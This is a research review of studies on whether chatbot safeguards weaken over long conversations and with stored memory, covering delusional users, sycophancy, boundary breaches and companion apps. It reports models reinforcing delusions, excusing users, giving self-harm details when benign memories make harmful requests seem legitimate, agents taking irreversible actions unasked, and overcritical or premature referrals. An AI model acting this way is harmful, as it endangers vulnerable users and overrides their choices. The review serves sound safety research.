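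The improvement makes sense because the earlier messages are also evidence about Lee. A single remark about reality being code could be philosophy or a joke, but after 50 turns of Lee's conversation it is much more likely to be a symptom. A good response should become more cautious as that history grows. Nicholls and colleagues kept the test messages the same, but the longer conversations also contained more evidence about Lee, so their results show that a long delusional history can improve a model's replies, not that length alone makes a model safer.

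The evidence also comes from only one invented conversation, with a single reply to each message at each length. Extra replies in two of the cases mostly took the same position as the first, so chance variation in single replies may not be a major problem. Relying on one conversation matters more, since another history could bring out different weaknesses. Nicholls and colleagues acknowledge that the conversation escalates gradually, much as known jailbreaks do, although Lee is not trying to defeat a safeguard. Deliberate attacks can exploit the same sensitivity to earlier text, but attackers choose that text for its effect on the model, so their success rates are weak evidence of what happens with ordinary users.

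### Safer at first, then weaker?

GPT-5.2 Instant became safer with more history, but GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, became less safe. This may be partly because the experiments began at different points. The shortest condition for GPT-5.2 had no history, while the excerpts in DelusionEval could already contain up to 19 earlier messages.

The first few dozen messages may be enough for a careful model to detect that the user is ill. Several hundred more would add little evidence of illness but many more examples of a chatbot playing along. If so, safeguards could strengthen early in a conversation and weaken later. Claude's safety score fits this pattern, rising sharply after 50 turns and falling somewhat after 116, but 12 messages with one reply each are too few to put much weight on the fall. GPT-5.2's score levelled off instead of falling.

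This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models, users and scoring methods. Researchers could test it by sending Lee's 12 messages to both models after 20, 100 and 500 messages of the same conversation. They would also need a neutral conversation of equal length to find out whether the delusional content caused any decline.

### Scripts in which the user gets worse

Tests in which the user's condition worsens are closer to how a real crisis might develop. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), for example, uses conversations in which delusional ideas first appear in turns 4 to 6 and become more fixed in turns 7 to 9. According to Nicholls and colleagues, earlier simulations mostly lasted 8 to 20 turns and tended to find that risk built up gradually. But if the user's messages become harder to answer over the conversation, a gradual rise in risk doesn't show that the safeguards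 have weakened.

*The Slow Drift of Support* has this problem by design. Cheng and colleagues created 50 simulated patients and tested each on three models, for up to 20 rounds. The patient either followed a fixed script or adapted to the chatbot's replies. A typical script begins with everyday problems, moves on to requests for a personal or professional commitment, and ends with urgent pressure. GPT-5.2 wrote the patients' profiles, played the patients and judged the replies.

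This structure guarantees that most breaches come fairly late. One patient, a 24-year-old barista, spends the first six rounds discussing busy shifts, tips and trouble with a roommate, which gives a chatbot little opportunity to breach a boundary.

Each test also ended at the first breach, so the study can't show whether a chatbot would have recovered in the next round or made worse promises from then on. Comparing the breach rate in round 5 with the rate in round 15 wouldn't answer this either, because a conversation reaches round 15 only if the chatbot has resisted until then. The conversations that last that long may involve easier patients or a more resistant model.

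The average round of the first breach is misleading as a ranking of models, because it leaves out the conversations without a breach:

| Model, fixed script | Conversations with a breach | Average round of first breach | Average if the rest count as 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 9.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 11.2 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.69 | 11.2 |

Grok-3 appears to fail soonest, although it got through more conversations without a breach than Gemini or DeepSeek did. If those conversations without a breach are counted as lasting all 20 rounds, the minimum possible, Grok-3 ties with Gemini and DeepSeek is the weakest.

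The adaptive patients provide better evidence of what makes a chatbot give way. Breaches came 3.5 to 5.5 rounds earlier than under the fixed script, depending on the model, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. Both versions used the same patient profile and maximum number of rounds, so how the patient applied pressure mattered. A person who challenges each refusal could get a chatbot to breach a boundary in a short conversation.

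In another study, the user's messages also grew more severe, but many models became safer. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a man who starts with ordinary worries about online privacy. He begins to sleep badly and withdraw from people, then suspects that algorithms are influencing his friends, colleagues and family. Four trained psychology students rated how far each reply recognised a possible mental-health problem.

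Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 began to describe his experiences in clinical terms between days 3 and 6 and did so consistently by day 10. GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking started on days 7 and 14, but became consistent only in the third or fourth week. Six other models, including GPT-4o, first did so on day 21 or later, and some never became consistent. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro took his ideas at face value for all 30 days.

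The 11 models that changed became more cautious as the evidence of illness mounted, so their caution doesn't show that longer conversations strengthen safeguards. Both scripts became more severe, but Cheng and colleagues' patients made failure more likely by pressing chatbots for promises, while this man's messages made his illness easier to recognize.

Two of the models, Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3, do show something like erosion. Each mentioned professional help once, on day 3, and never again, although the man was getting worse. This evidence isn't conclusive, because he wrote on day 3 that he was losing sleep, while some later messages asked only about technology. A referral may have seemed more natural on day 3 for that reason. Sending the day 3 message again on day 30 would have allowed a direct comparison.

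Models that recognised the problem did not always respond protectively. The two GPT-5.1 models eventually described the man's experiences clinically and offered plenty of emotional support, but they never advised him to spend less time with the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on 28 of the 30 days, starting on day 3. Sterna and colleagues consider this premature, since the man had described only mild and ambiguous experiences and might have benefited from reassurance and help in testing his fears. A chatbot can also fail people by sending them away too soon, and a score that rewards every referral would not detect that failure.

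### Repeated suggestions in medical questions

Guo and colleagues used medical questions and drew the wrong suggestions at random, so the last suggestion should on average be no more tempting than the first. This avoids the problem of rising severity, although the questions don't involve a person in crisis.

Most of the 17 models did worse than when they saw all the options at once: 14 on one set of examination questions, 16 on another, and 14 on the cases from medical journals. Being larger didn't reliably prevent these losses. Llama 3 70B lost 17 percentage points on each set of examination questions and 29 on the journal cases. On the first set, models lost an average of 16.4 points when they had to defend a correct answer and 32.4 when they had to keep saying that none of the options was right.

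Guo and colleagues call this loss a "conversation tax" and attribute it to an exposure effect. Their main measure, *C*<sub>T</sub>, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every turn up to turn *T*. This share can't rise as turns are added, so a fall in it doesn't by itself show erosion.

The same data could be used to test for erosion. The ratio *C*<sub>T</sub>/*C*<sub>T−1</sub> is the share of models' surviving right answers that also survive the next suggestion. If *C* falls from 90% to 81% to 73%, the ratio stays at about 0.9 and exposure explains the whole loss. If the last figure is 65% instead, the ratio drops to 0.8, so the model has become easier to mislead. However, these conversations can last only a few turns before the wrong answers run out, so even a clear fall in the ratio would reveal little about what happens after 300 messages.

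### Which models hold up best

These studies rank models differently, partly because they use different standards for a good reply. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the two best safety records in Lee's conversation. Nicholls and colleagues, who scored warmth separately from risk, also found its replies with the full history the warmest. DelusionEval, by contrast, counts expressions of friendship among the relational behaviours linked to harm, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed them in 40.8% of the relevant tests, four times as often as GPT-5.4. That result may reflect a real weakness in the newer Claude model, or the same warmth as Opus 4.5 scored under a stricter rule.

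The studies agree that a newer version can behave very differently from the one before it. Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised the deteriorating man's condition, whereas Sonnet 4.5 did so on day 6. GPT-5.0 Instant helped build Lee's delusion in September 2025, and by December GPT-5.2 Instant was resisting it. A result about conversation length therefore applies to the version the researchers tested, and possibly only under the same conditions. DelusionEval and Nicholls and colleagues' study both used the API, except for the conversation that created Lee's history. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit using 20-turn conversations, compares API replies with those in the ordinary chat interface, which researchers almost never test.

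The studies differ most in whether they can separate a change in the model from a change in what the user writes:

| Study | Users | Models | Length | Main outcome | Same severity at each length? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Logs of 18 people who reported harm | GPT-5.4 for the effects of length | Excerpts of up to 20 messages, plus up to 400 earlier ones | More delusional and relational replies, and less discouragement of harm | Yes, the final message is identical |
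| Nicholls and colleagues | One invented user, played by a researcher | 5 | 0, 50 or 116 turns of history | Risk rose clearly in two models; safety rose in two others | Yes, but the history contains more evidence of illness |
| Cheng and colleagues | 50 simulated patients | 3 | Up to 20 rounds | A boundary breach in about 87% of conversations | No, pressure rises by design |
| Sterna and colleagues | One scripted user | 15 | 30 user messages | 11 models recognised a possible illness; 4 never did | No, the user deteriorates |
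| Guo and colleagues | None; medical questions | 17 | A few turns | Most models kept correct answers less often | Roughly, since the order of wrong answers is random |

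## Experiments that vary what the chatbot remembers

In most experiments, giving models a memory of the user makes them more likely to agree with that user, and in one it also makes them answer harmful requests more often. Researchers have published much less about how memory affects the way models respond to users in crisis.

### Separating knowledge from length

When a woman asks whether she was wrong to miss a friend's birthday, a chatbot might excuse her more often if her past chats are in its context. The model may be responding to what those chats reveal about her, but length alone can also change a model's replies, so any long text might have had the same effect.

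To separate the effect of what a chatbot knows about a user from the effect of a long conversation, researchers usually ask it the same question with no history, with irrelevant text as long as the user's history, and with the history itself or a profile of the user. If the chatbot excuses a user's behavior 40% of the time with no history, 50% with irrelevant text and 65% with her own chats, its knowledge of her accounts for 15 of the 25 added percentage points.

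Profiles can be real or invented. Real profiles contain what people tell chatbots, while invented ones can be assigned at random so that the user's details are unrelated to the question. Some experiments also tell the model to personalise its reply, and that instruction may have its own effect.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) made the most complete comparison of this kind in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They recruited 38 students from 11 US colleges who already used chatbots regularly, and asked them to send their everyday questions to a study website for two weeks. The website passed each student's questions to GPT-4.1 Mini in one continuous chat. The students sent an average of 90 questions each, and the average chat history was about 34,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

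The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". They had adapted the dilemmas from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

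Each model answered without context, after unrelated conversations as long as a student's history, with the history itself, and with a memory profile condensed from it. The first column of figures gives the share of sycophantic replies without context, and the others give the change in percentage points:

| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Real chat history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
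| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no increase reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no increase reported | no clear change | no clear change |

(Strictly, the regression gives these changes for students who were neither men nor liberals, but it found no significant differences between the groups.)

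For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, a student's real history raised sycophancy about as much as unrelated text did, so most of the increase had little to do with the student. Only Llama's sycophancy rose much more with the real history. Its figures are the least reliable, however, because it produced gibberish with 38% of the real histories and 55% of the unrelated texts, and the researchers had to exclude those responses.

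The memory profiles had by far the largest effects. Length can't be the reason, because the profiles were condensed versions of the same histories. But the prompt that contained the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction matters more than the information about the user. Their data support this, since sycophancy was no higher when a model had guessed a student's personality more accurately. Giving the models the same instruction with a stranger's profile would be a good test.

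Llama 4 Scout did not become more agreeable with a memory profile, possibly because it was bad at building one. GPT-5.1 is the more encouraging exception, because neither the chat history nor the profile clearly changed how often it excused the user. But it was not especially critical to begin with, since it excused the user in 41% of replies without any context.

Mirroring a user's politics, unlike excusing their behaviour, apparently requires the model to know something about them. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible US government policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. Adding a student's history made no clear difference to the ratings on average, but the match was closer when the model had guessed the student's politics more accurately. Each step up a five-step accuracy scale went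 with a rating 0.20 points higher on a four-point scale for Claude and 0.12 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini.

The dilemmas were everyday conflicts over matters such as food and travel, so the experiment did not test how chatbots respond to crises. It also did not test commercial chatbots' memory systems, because developers don't offer them through the API.

### Beliefs kept in memory

A stored belief can also distort the answer to a question that has nothing to do with the user's opinions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it memory-induced sycophancy when stored beliefs or personal attributes lead a model to defer to the user or reinforce the user's views on a question that calls for an objective answer. For example, a note that the user considers the stock market a swindle should not change an explanation of how pension funds invest.

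Their benchmark, released in February 2026, contains 200 tests of this failure. Each test puts an average of ten notes about an invented user into the system prompt, followed by a neutral question. The median failure rate across 18 models was nearly 98%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 59%, while Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and a Qwen model failed every test.

These rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The researchers ran an automated search for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, then tested the most effective ones on models that had not been part of the search. Each model also answered every question three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure, so GPT-5.2's 59% could mean that only about 20% of its individual answers were bad.

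Comparisons within the benchmark are more useful. Failures became much less common when Pulipaka and colleagues switched memory off, so the notes caused many of them. Placing questions at the end of a longer conversation made little difference, whether or not the earlier turns were on the same subject. This suggests the notes mattered more than conversation length, although most models' failure rates were already so close to 100% that they had little room to rise.

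When the researchers gave the model only notes that closely resembled the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% on average. But in separate tests where the model needed a note to answer well, this filtering raised the failure rate from 20% to 97%.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without memory and with four kinds of memory system. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%. The drop is less alarming than it sounds, because fewer than a quarter of the 1,700 tests concern sycophancy. Most of the others penalise repetition or irrelevant personal remarks, and a model can hardly make personal remarks without information about the user.

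However, the scores for sycophancy alone also dropped. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance, GPT-4o-mini's score against false factual statements fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. When the user wanted support in a moral or social dilemma, its score fell from 83 to between 43 and 51. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 21 to 33 points on the same two kinds of test.

Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems retrieved notes even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. A chatbot may therefore treat an old remark as more important than the user's current question.

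### How an agent reuses its own agreement

In both benchmarks the researchers supplied the history. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, instead let the software decide what to remember. They tested 16 models in OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent, two personal agents that keep profiles, memories and reusable instructions from one chat to the next. One of their examples shows how agreement becomes permanent:

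1. A user insists that throwing belongings away is never right, and wants a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving.
2. The agent accepts the idea instead of challenging it.
3. The agent writes in the user's profile that the user prefers this method.
4. A new chat begins. The old conversation is gone, but the agent can read the note.
5. The user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method. The agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

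At step 5, nothing in the context shows that the note began with the agent agreeing to a doubtful claim. The note may also be more definite than anything the user said. In 38.8% of runs, the agents recorded the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a standard procedure, and in 25.0% they didn't record where the claim came from.

When the agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it had not. Each figure averages four measures, such as siding with the claim and treating it as fact. The gap overstates the effect of saving if agents tend to save claims they would have repeated anyway. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap from 32.5 points to 28.4, and comparing runs of the same model in the same agent reduces it to 25.3. Neither comparison fully removes the problem, because the agents still chose what to save.

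Mao and colleagues provided better evidence by strongly instructing the model MiniMax-M3 not to save the claim. The failure rate fell by about 6 percentage points, to the level of runs without a saved note, but the instruction reduced saving by only 9 to 10 points. If a saved note raises the failure rate by 25 to 30 points, less saving explains about half of the improvement. The instruction may also have made the agent more sceptical of the claim, and the agent exaggerated less often in the notes it still wrote.

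A user can correct the problem afterwards, and asking the agent to change the note helps more than taking the claim back in conversation. Two turns of asking for changes to the note reduced failures to about the level of runs that had saved nothing, even though roughly three quarters of the saved claims were still in the files.

Newer models fail much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. Across four model families, the newest models failed 40.8% of the time with a saved claim and 16.8% without one, compared with 75.9% and 47.3% for their predecessors. A saved claim now more than doubles the failure rate, although the increase has shrunk slightly, from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points.

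The benchmark runs through the loop only once. An agent could write a new, firmer note after step 5, making the claim stronger with every chat, but the researchers left longer histories for future work.

Memories can cause errors even when there was no reason to doubt the user's original claim. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), memories from harmless earlier chats led agents to take irreversible actions in simulated high-stakes tasks without asking the user. Some of the agents' notes were broader than what the user had said, and some agents overgeneralised even from a plain transcript. Other memories made agents too critical. When they remembered that uncritical feedback had hurt the user, they invented flaws in sound arguments and gave correct proofs too little credit.

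### Warmer replies that still disagree

Knowing about the user can change a chatbot's tone without changing its judgement. Kelley and Riedl (2026) measured the two separately in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They invented 500 users with random combinations of age, education, personality and other traits. Nine models answered questions with and without one of these profiles, and received no instruction on how to use it. GPT-4o-mini compared the two answers in each pair, so a result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

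For open-ended personal advice, the answer with the profile was more emotionally validating than the one without it in 65.8% of pairs and more hedged in 70.0%, but it accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 26.8%. The models used the profile to suggest a different explanation of the problem, in a kind tone. In dilemmas where the user was at fault, the profile again made replies warmer but had no consistent effect on whether the model held the user responsible (50.3%).

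In debates, the profile had the opposite effect. When a user agreed or disagreed with an argument the model had just made, the response generated with the profile was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role, as an adviser in one case and a peer in the other. They may be right, but the user also stated a strong opinion in the debates, while the researchers had reduced the advice questions to short, neutral ones that gave the model less to defer to.

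They also checked whether any extra text would have the same effect in the debates. With Qwen3-235B, neutral text left the results near 50%, while a few demographic facts raised them to 74% when the user agreed and 84% when the user disagreed. The information about the person therefore mattered here. Jain and colleagues found that unrelated text could raise sycophancy, but they used tens of thousands of tokens and different models.

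The two studies' results are harder to reconcile for users who were in the wrong, because both studies took their dilemmas from the same kind of Reddit forum. Memory profiles made three of the models Jain and colleagues tested much more likely to excuse the user, while invented profiles had no consistent effect in Kelley and Riedl's experiment. Only Jain and colleagues instructed the models to personalise their answers, which could explain the difference. If so, developers could reduce the problem by changing that instruction, without removing the chatbot's memory of the user.

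In a longer argument with ten rounds of objections, the model changed its position more often as the debate went on, but again no more often with only a profile of its opponent than without one. It changed its position significantly more often when the opponent also cited invented personal experiences in every rebuttal. Users often tell chatbots about their own experiences, so this condition may be closer to a conversation with a companion chatbot than the profile alone is. Kelley and Riedl also point out that people may mistake a warm, hedged answer for agreement even when its content is independent.

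### Harmless memories and harmful requests

All of these results concern agreement. The main evidence on refusals comes from *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* by Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested repeated medical suggestions. They argue that ordinary facts about a user can make a harmful request look innocent, which they call intent legitimation. In their example, the model refuses a dangerous request when it has no information about the user, but when it has notes about the user's hiking trips, it treats the same request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

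To test the idea, the researchers put harmful requests from existing safety tests to five models, each with no memory and with five memory systems. The memories came from invented everyday conversations about hobbies, work and plans, and contained nothing malicious. An automatic judge counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the request and gave details that someone could act on. The ranges show the lowest and highest results among the five memory systems:

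| Model | All requests, no memory | All requests, with memory | Self-harm, no memory | Self-harm, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 5% | 11.0–17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 16% | 16.6–21.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 4% | 10.1–19.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 2% | 5.8–12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 1% | 20.4–39.8% |

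Harmful answers about self-harm became more common in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The increase was sometimes tiny for GPT-4o-mini, but DeepSeek's rate rose from 1% to at least 20%. The no-memory figures are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per category, so DeepSeek's 1% may be a single answer. Even so, an increase that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

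Guo and colleagues did not test irrelevant text of the same length. But each memory system supplied only three notes per question, so length is unlikely to explain the results. They also gave GPT-4o memories of harmless conversations on one theme, such as money troubles, illness or depression. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the request. For other requests, GPT-4o refused about as often as before or more often. So the content of the memories seems to matter more than the amount.

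This pattern is worrying for someone in crisis. A note that a user has been depressed should make a chatbot more careful with a request about self-harm, but the study's description suggests that it can instead make the request seem understandable and therefore acceptable. The researchers also rewrote the harmful requests to fit each invented user's life. The largest increase was for Deborah, who had lost close relatives and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. Evan, whose chats were mostly about daily routine, had the lowest rate.

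As a remedy, the researchers had the agent look for memories that might excuse the request, and then reminded the model not to use personal information to justify anything unsafe. Harmful answers fell by about 27% on average. They regard this as evidence that intent legitimation is the main cause. But with two of the three memory systems in this test, GPT-4o-mini gave fewer harmful answers with the reminder (about 19.5%) than it had with no memory and no reminder (23.1%). The reminder must therefore have made the model more cautious in general, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with memory.

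The internal activity of Qwen3-8B provides better support. A harmful request normally produces activity similar to that produced by other harmful requests, but when the context included memories, the activity shifted towards that produced by harmless requests.

None of the five models is current, and the newest, DeepSeek-V3.2, had the largest increases. The requests were openly harmful single messages with no surrounding conversation, so they test refusals and not crisis responses.

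### Crisis responses

OpenAI's internal tests suggest that its safety summaries make later replies more careful, but independent evidence is scarce. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing it. The study used simulated users based on the donated chat histories of 22 people. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with Gemma 4 31B, which kept a memory of them. In most runs, the user had a crisis halfway through that involved suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Mental-health professionals helped write the crises and set the standards for a good reply.

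The model had its memory in every run, so the study can't show whether remembering the crisis made its advice better or worse. The study could only compare runs with and without a crisis. After a crisis, the model's advice fitted the user's readiness less well than at the same stage of a run without one. Its main error was recommending things too early, especially to users whose recovery had stalled. It did this less often when the user brought the crisis up again, but the new message was itself a reminder, so memory may have contributed nothing.

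The model rarely gave plainly unproductive advice, but it often failed to ask how the user had been since the crisis or to help plan what to do next.

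## Companion and character platforms

Companion platforms combine very long conversations with stored memory, and they openly invite users to treat the chatbot as a friend or partner. This makes them a natural place to study whether safeguards weaken over time, but most researchers have tested them only in new or short conversations. Those tests show that the safeguards are often poor from the start, and provide very little evidence about whether they get worse.

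### How the product can work against a safeguard

Character.AI hosts tens of millions of user-written characters. Replika gives each user a single companion, which can be a friend or a romantic partner. The number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to figures quoted in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a walk-through of five such apps.

Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations can move a model away from its trained assistant character. A companion app instructs the model to play a different character before the user writes anything, so any protection that depends on the assistant character may be weak from the first message.

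Suppose a woman has spent months talking to a character who captains a ship in 1850, and one night she writes that she wants to die. A good crisis response would mention a helpline, but telephones don't exist in the captain's world. Giving her the number would break the illusion when she most wants it, while staying in character would offer her sympathy but no help. Users notice such breaks. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, searched a Replika forum for posts about faults and intimacy from 2017 to 2020, before the app used modern language models. "Scripted", which also describes a standard referral, was one of the most common terms, with 1,378 mentions.

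User-written characters make the problem harder because the platform can't review every one, and some claim an authority they lack. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* reports 176 million conversations with one Character.AI character called Psychologist. The therapy chatbots in that study mostly avoided openly harmful statements but handled severe mental-health concerns poorly.

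When a user threatens suicide during role-play, the threat may be part of the story, or the user may mean it. A chatbot has to treat some dark scenes as fiction to be useful for role-play, but it would be dangerous if it never recognized a real emergency.

Memory is part of what these products sell. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, argue that it gives users the sense of a shared history, so that a forgotten detail can feel like damage to the relationship. When an ordinary assistant starts to reply badly, the user can easily open a new chat, but starting over with a companion means losing that shared history.

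Companion apps also earn money from returning users, which may discourage them from referring a user to someone else. *Playing Games with My Heart*, a walk-through of companion apps' interfaces, found many game-like rewards and dark patterns, which are designs that steer people against their own interests. These incentives are a plausible cause of weak safeguards, but the study did not test whether the apps with the strongest incentives also respond worst in a crisis.

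### Audits with simulated users

Three audits from 2025 and 2026 tested real apps with fictional vulnerable users. The earliest, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants with standardised prompts from a teenager in crisis over suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. Two paediatricians rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

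In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine people, including men and women with depression, eating disorders or post-traumatic stress. On Replika, each persona exchanged about 40 introductory messages with a companion set up as a boyfriend or girlfriend, then went through risky scenarios of up to 15 turns. The researchers later repeated the procedure on Character.AI.

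The largest audit comes from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each. Six simulated users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, were either having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide. They talked to Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general chatbots. GPT-5.4 flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the replies.

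| Audit | Result for companions | Result for general chatbots | Did it test long use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewster and colleagues | 22.2% of conversations appropriate; 11.1% included a referral | 83.3% appropriate; 73.3% included a referral | No, only standardised prompts |
| Juneja and Lomidze | 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful; 35.7% of Character.AI's | Not tested | No, only a brief shared history |
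| Liao and colleagues | Five or more harmful flags in 77–93% of conversations | Five or more in 10–83% | No, 20 exchanges |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the audits. Five flags also don't necessarily mean five bad replies, since one reply can receive several. But in both audits that compared companions with general chatbots, the companions usually did worse. Even for empathy, Brewster and colleagues' raters gave top marks to only 42% of the companions' conversations, compared with 93% of the assistants'. Part of the gap in referrals may come from the method, because an audit that scores the chatbot's text may miss a helpline that the app displays outside the conversation.

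Juneja and Lomidze's results show where Replika's agreeable manner did the most damage. About 91% of its replies supported or mirrored what the user had said, and only 1.4% refused or set a boundary. None of its replies to active suicidal thoughts was harmful. But when the users with eating disorders pledged to restrict their food, 56.2% of the replies were harmful, and when the depressed users withdrew from other people, 46.9% were. "You don't need anyone else," Replika told one of them. The app therefore handled the most recognisable emergency much better than dangers that sounded like personal resolutions. (The percentages suggest that each of these figures rests on only about 32 replies.)

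Liao and colleagues found Replika far less safe with suicidal users. Its conversations averaged 6.0 flags when the user had suicidal thoughts and 18.0 when the user was planning suicide. The two audits probably used different versions of the app, and Liao and colleagues also penalised replies that merely played down the danger or took the place of professional care. They warn that their judge may flag more when the danger is more explicit, but that can't fully explain Replika's increase, because GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3 between the same two conditions.

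Replika's higher count for planning is not erosion, because the two conditions were separate conversations of equal length.

The choice of character changed the kind of harm more than the amount. Liao and colleagues tested a bully, a best friend and a therapist on Character.AI's default model. With users who had suicidal thoughts, the bully shamed them an average of 4.6 times per conversation, while the best friend almost never did. When the user was planning suicide, the best friend received slightly more flags than the bully (21.2 versus 19.7), largely because it endorsed harmful beliefs more often.

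Grok 4.3 is the main evidence that a chatbot can show a companion's failures without a companion persona. It is a general chatbot, and the researchers used it in its default mode, yet 82.5% of its conversations had at least five flags, compared with 76.7% of Replika's. It also offered itself as a substitute for human contact more often than any of the companions did. The other three general chatbots had much lower rates of conversations with at least five flags, at 10–36%.

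### A study of real conversations

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, studied how chatbots respond when real users are vulnerable. They analysed about 47,000 messages from two sources. Character.AI and Replika users donated some of their own conversations, and the rest of the messages came from an experiment in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot with memory between sessions and a minimal system prompt.

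| Chatbot | Users | Conversations | Turns | Median turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 47 | 98 | 6,304 | 32 |
| Replika | 45 | 47 | 26,492 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 110 | 386 | 14,386 | 30 |

A few very long conversations account for most of the Replika turns. The researchers also excluded role-play unconnected with the user's real life and chats that were little more than greetings. These exclusions were sensible for studying sincere distress, but they removed much of what people do on Character.AI.

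Gemini 3 Flash sorted every user message into one of five categories: distress with an outside cause, such as a death or a difficult boss; distress from within, such as hopelessness; a request for help with a personal problem; a significant belief about the world; or nothing vulnerable. It sorted the replies into seven: pushback, boundary-setting or referral; expressions of care and availability; advice; follow-up questions; validation of feelings; agreement with a belief; and everything else. Its agreement with two human annotators was moderate to good, but it missed about two thirds of the replies that they labelled as pushback, boundary-setting or referral, so the true rates of these replies are higher than the reported ones.

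The aim was to infer each chatbot's response policy, meaning the probability of each kind of reply to each kind of message. Chu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer decides what to reward and the system learns behaviour that earns the reward. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and works back to rewards that would explain it:

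1. Count how often each kind of user message follows each combination of message and reply, for example how often someone is still distressed after a follow-up question.
2. Give each of the 35 combinations a reward, and adjust the rewards until a chatbot that usually, but not always, picks the most valuable reply would behave like the real one.
3. Turn the values into probabilities with π(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *Q* is the value of reply *a* to message *s*, including the value of what is likely to follow.

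If a follow-up question has a reward 1 higher than advice, for example, the chatbot is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely to ask the question as to give advice. The rewards only summarise behaviour and don't show what a company trained its model to do. The probabilities can be treated as smoothed frequencies, since they predicted new conversations about as well as simple counting did and were clearly better only for rare combinations.

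The method uses only the user's latest message to predict the chatbot's next reply. Adding the chatbot's previous reply raised the accuracy of these predictions by 5 to 18 percentage points. This is consistent with models imitating their own replies, though a user who stays on one subject would produce a similar pattern.

All three chatbots mostly answered requests for help with advice. They differed more when users were distressed:

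- GPT-4.1 favoured advice. When the distress came from within, its probability of giving advice was 25 percentage points higher than Character.AI's and 30 points higher than Replika's.
- Replika mostly asked follow-up questions.
- Character.AI had no dominant response. It validated feelings more often than GPT-4.1, but it also gave more replies that did not address the distress at all. Its conversations involved 112 different characters, so the average may not describe any of them.

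These are differences between sets of conversations as much as between products, because the users and the method of collection also differed.

### Four weeks with GPT-4.1

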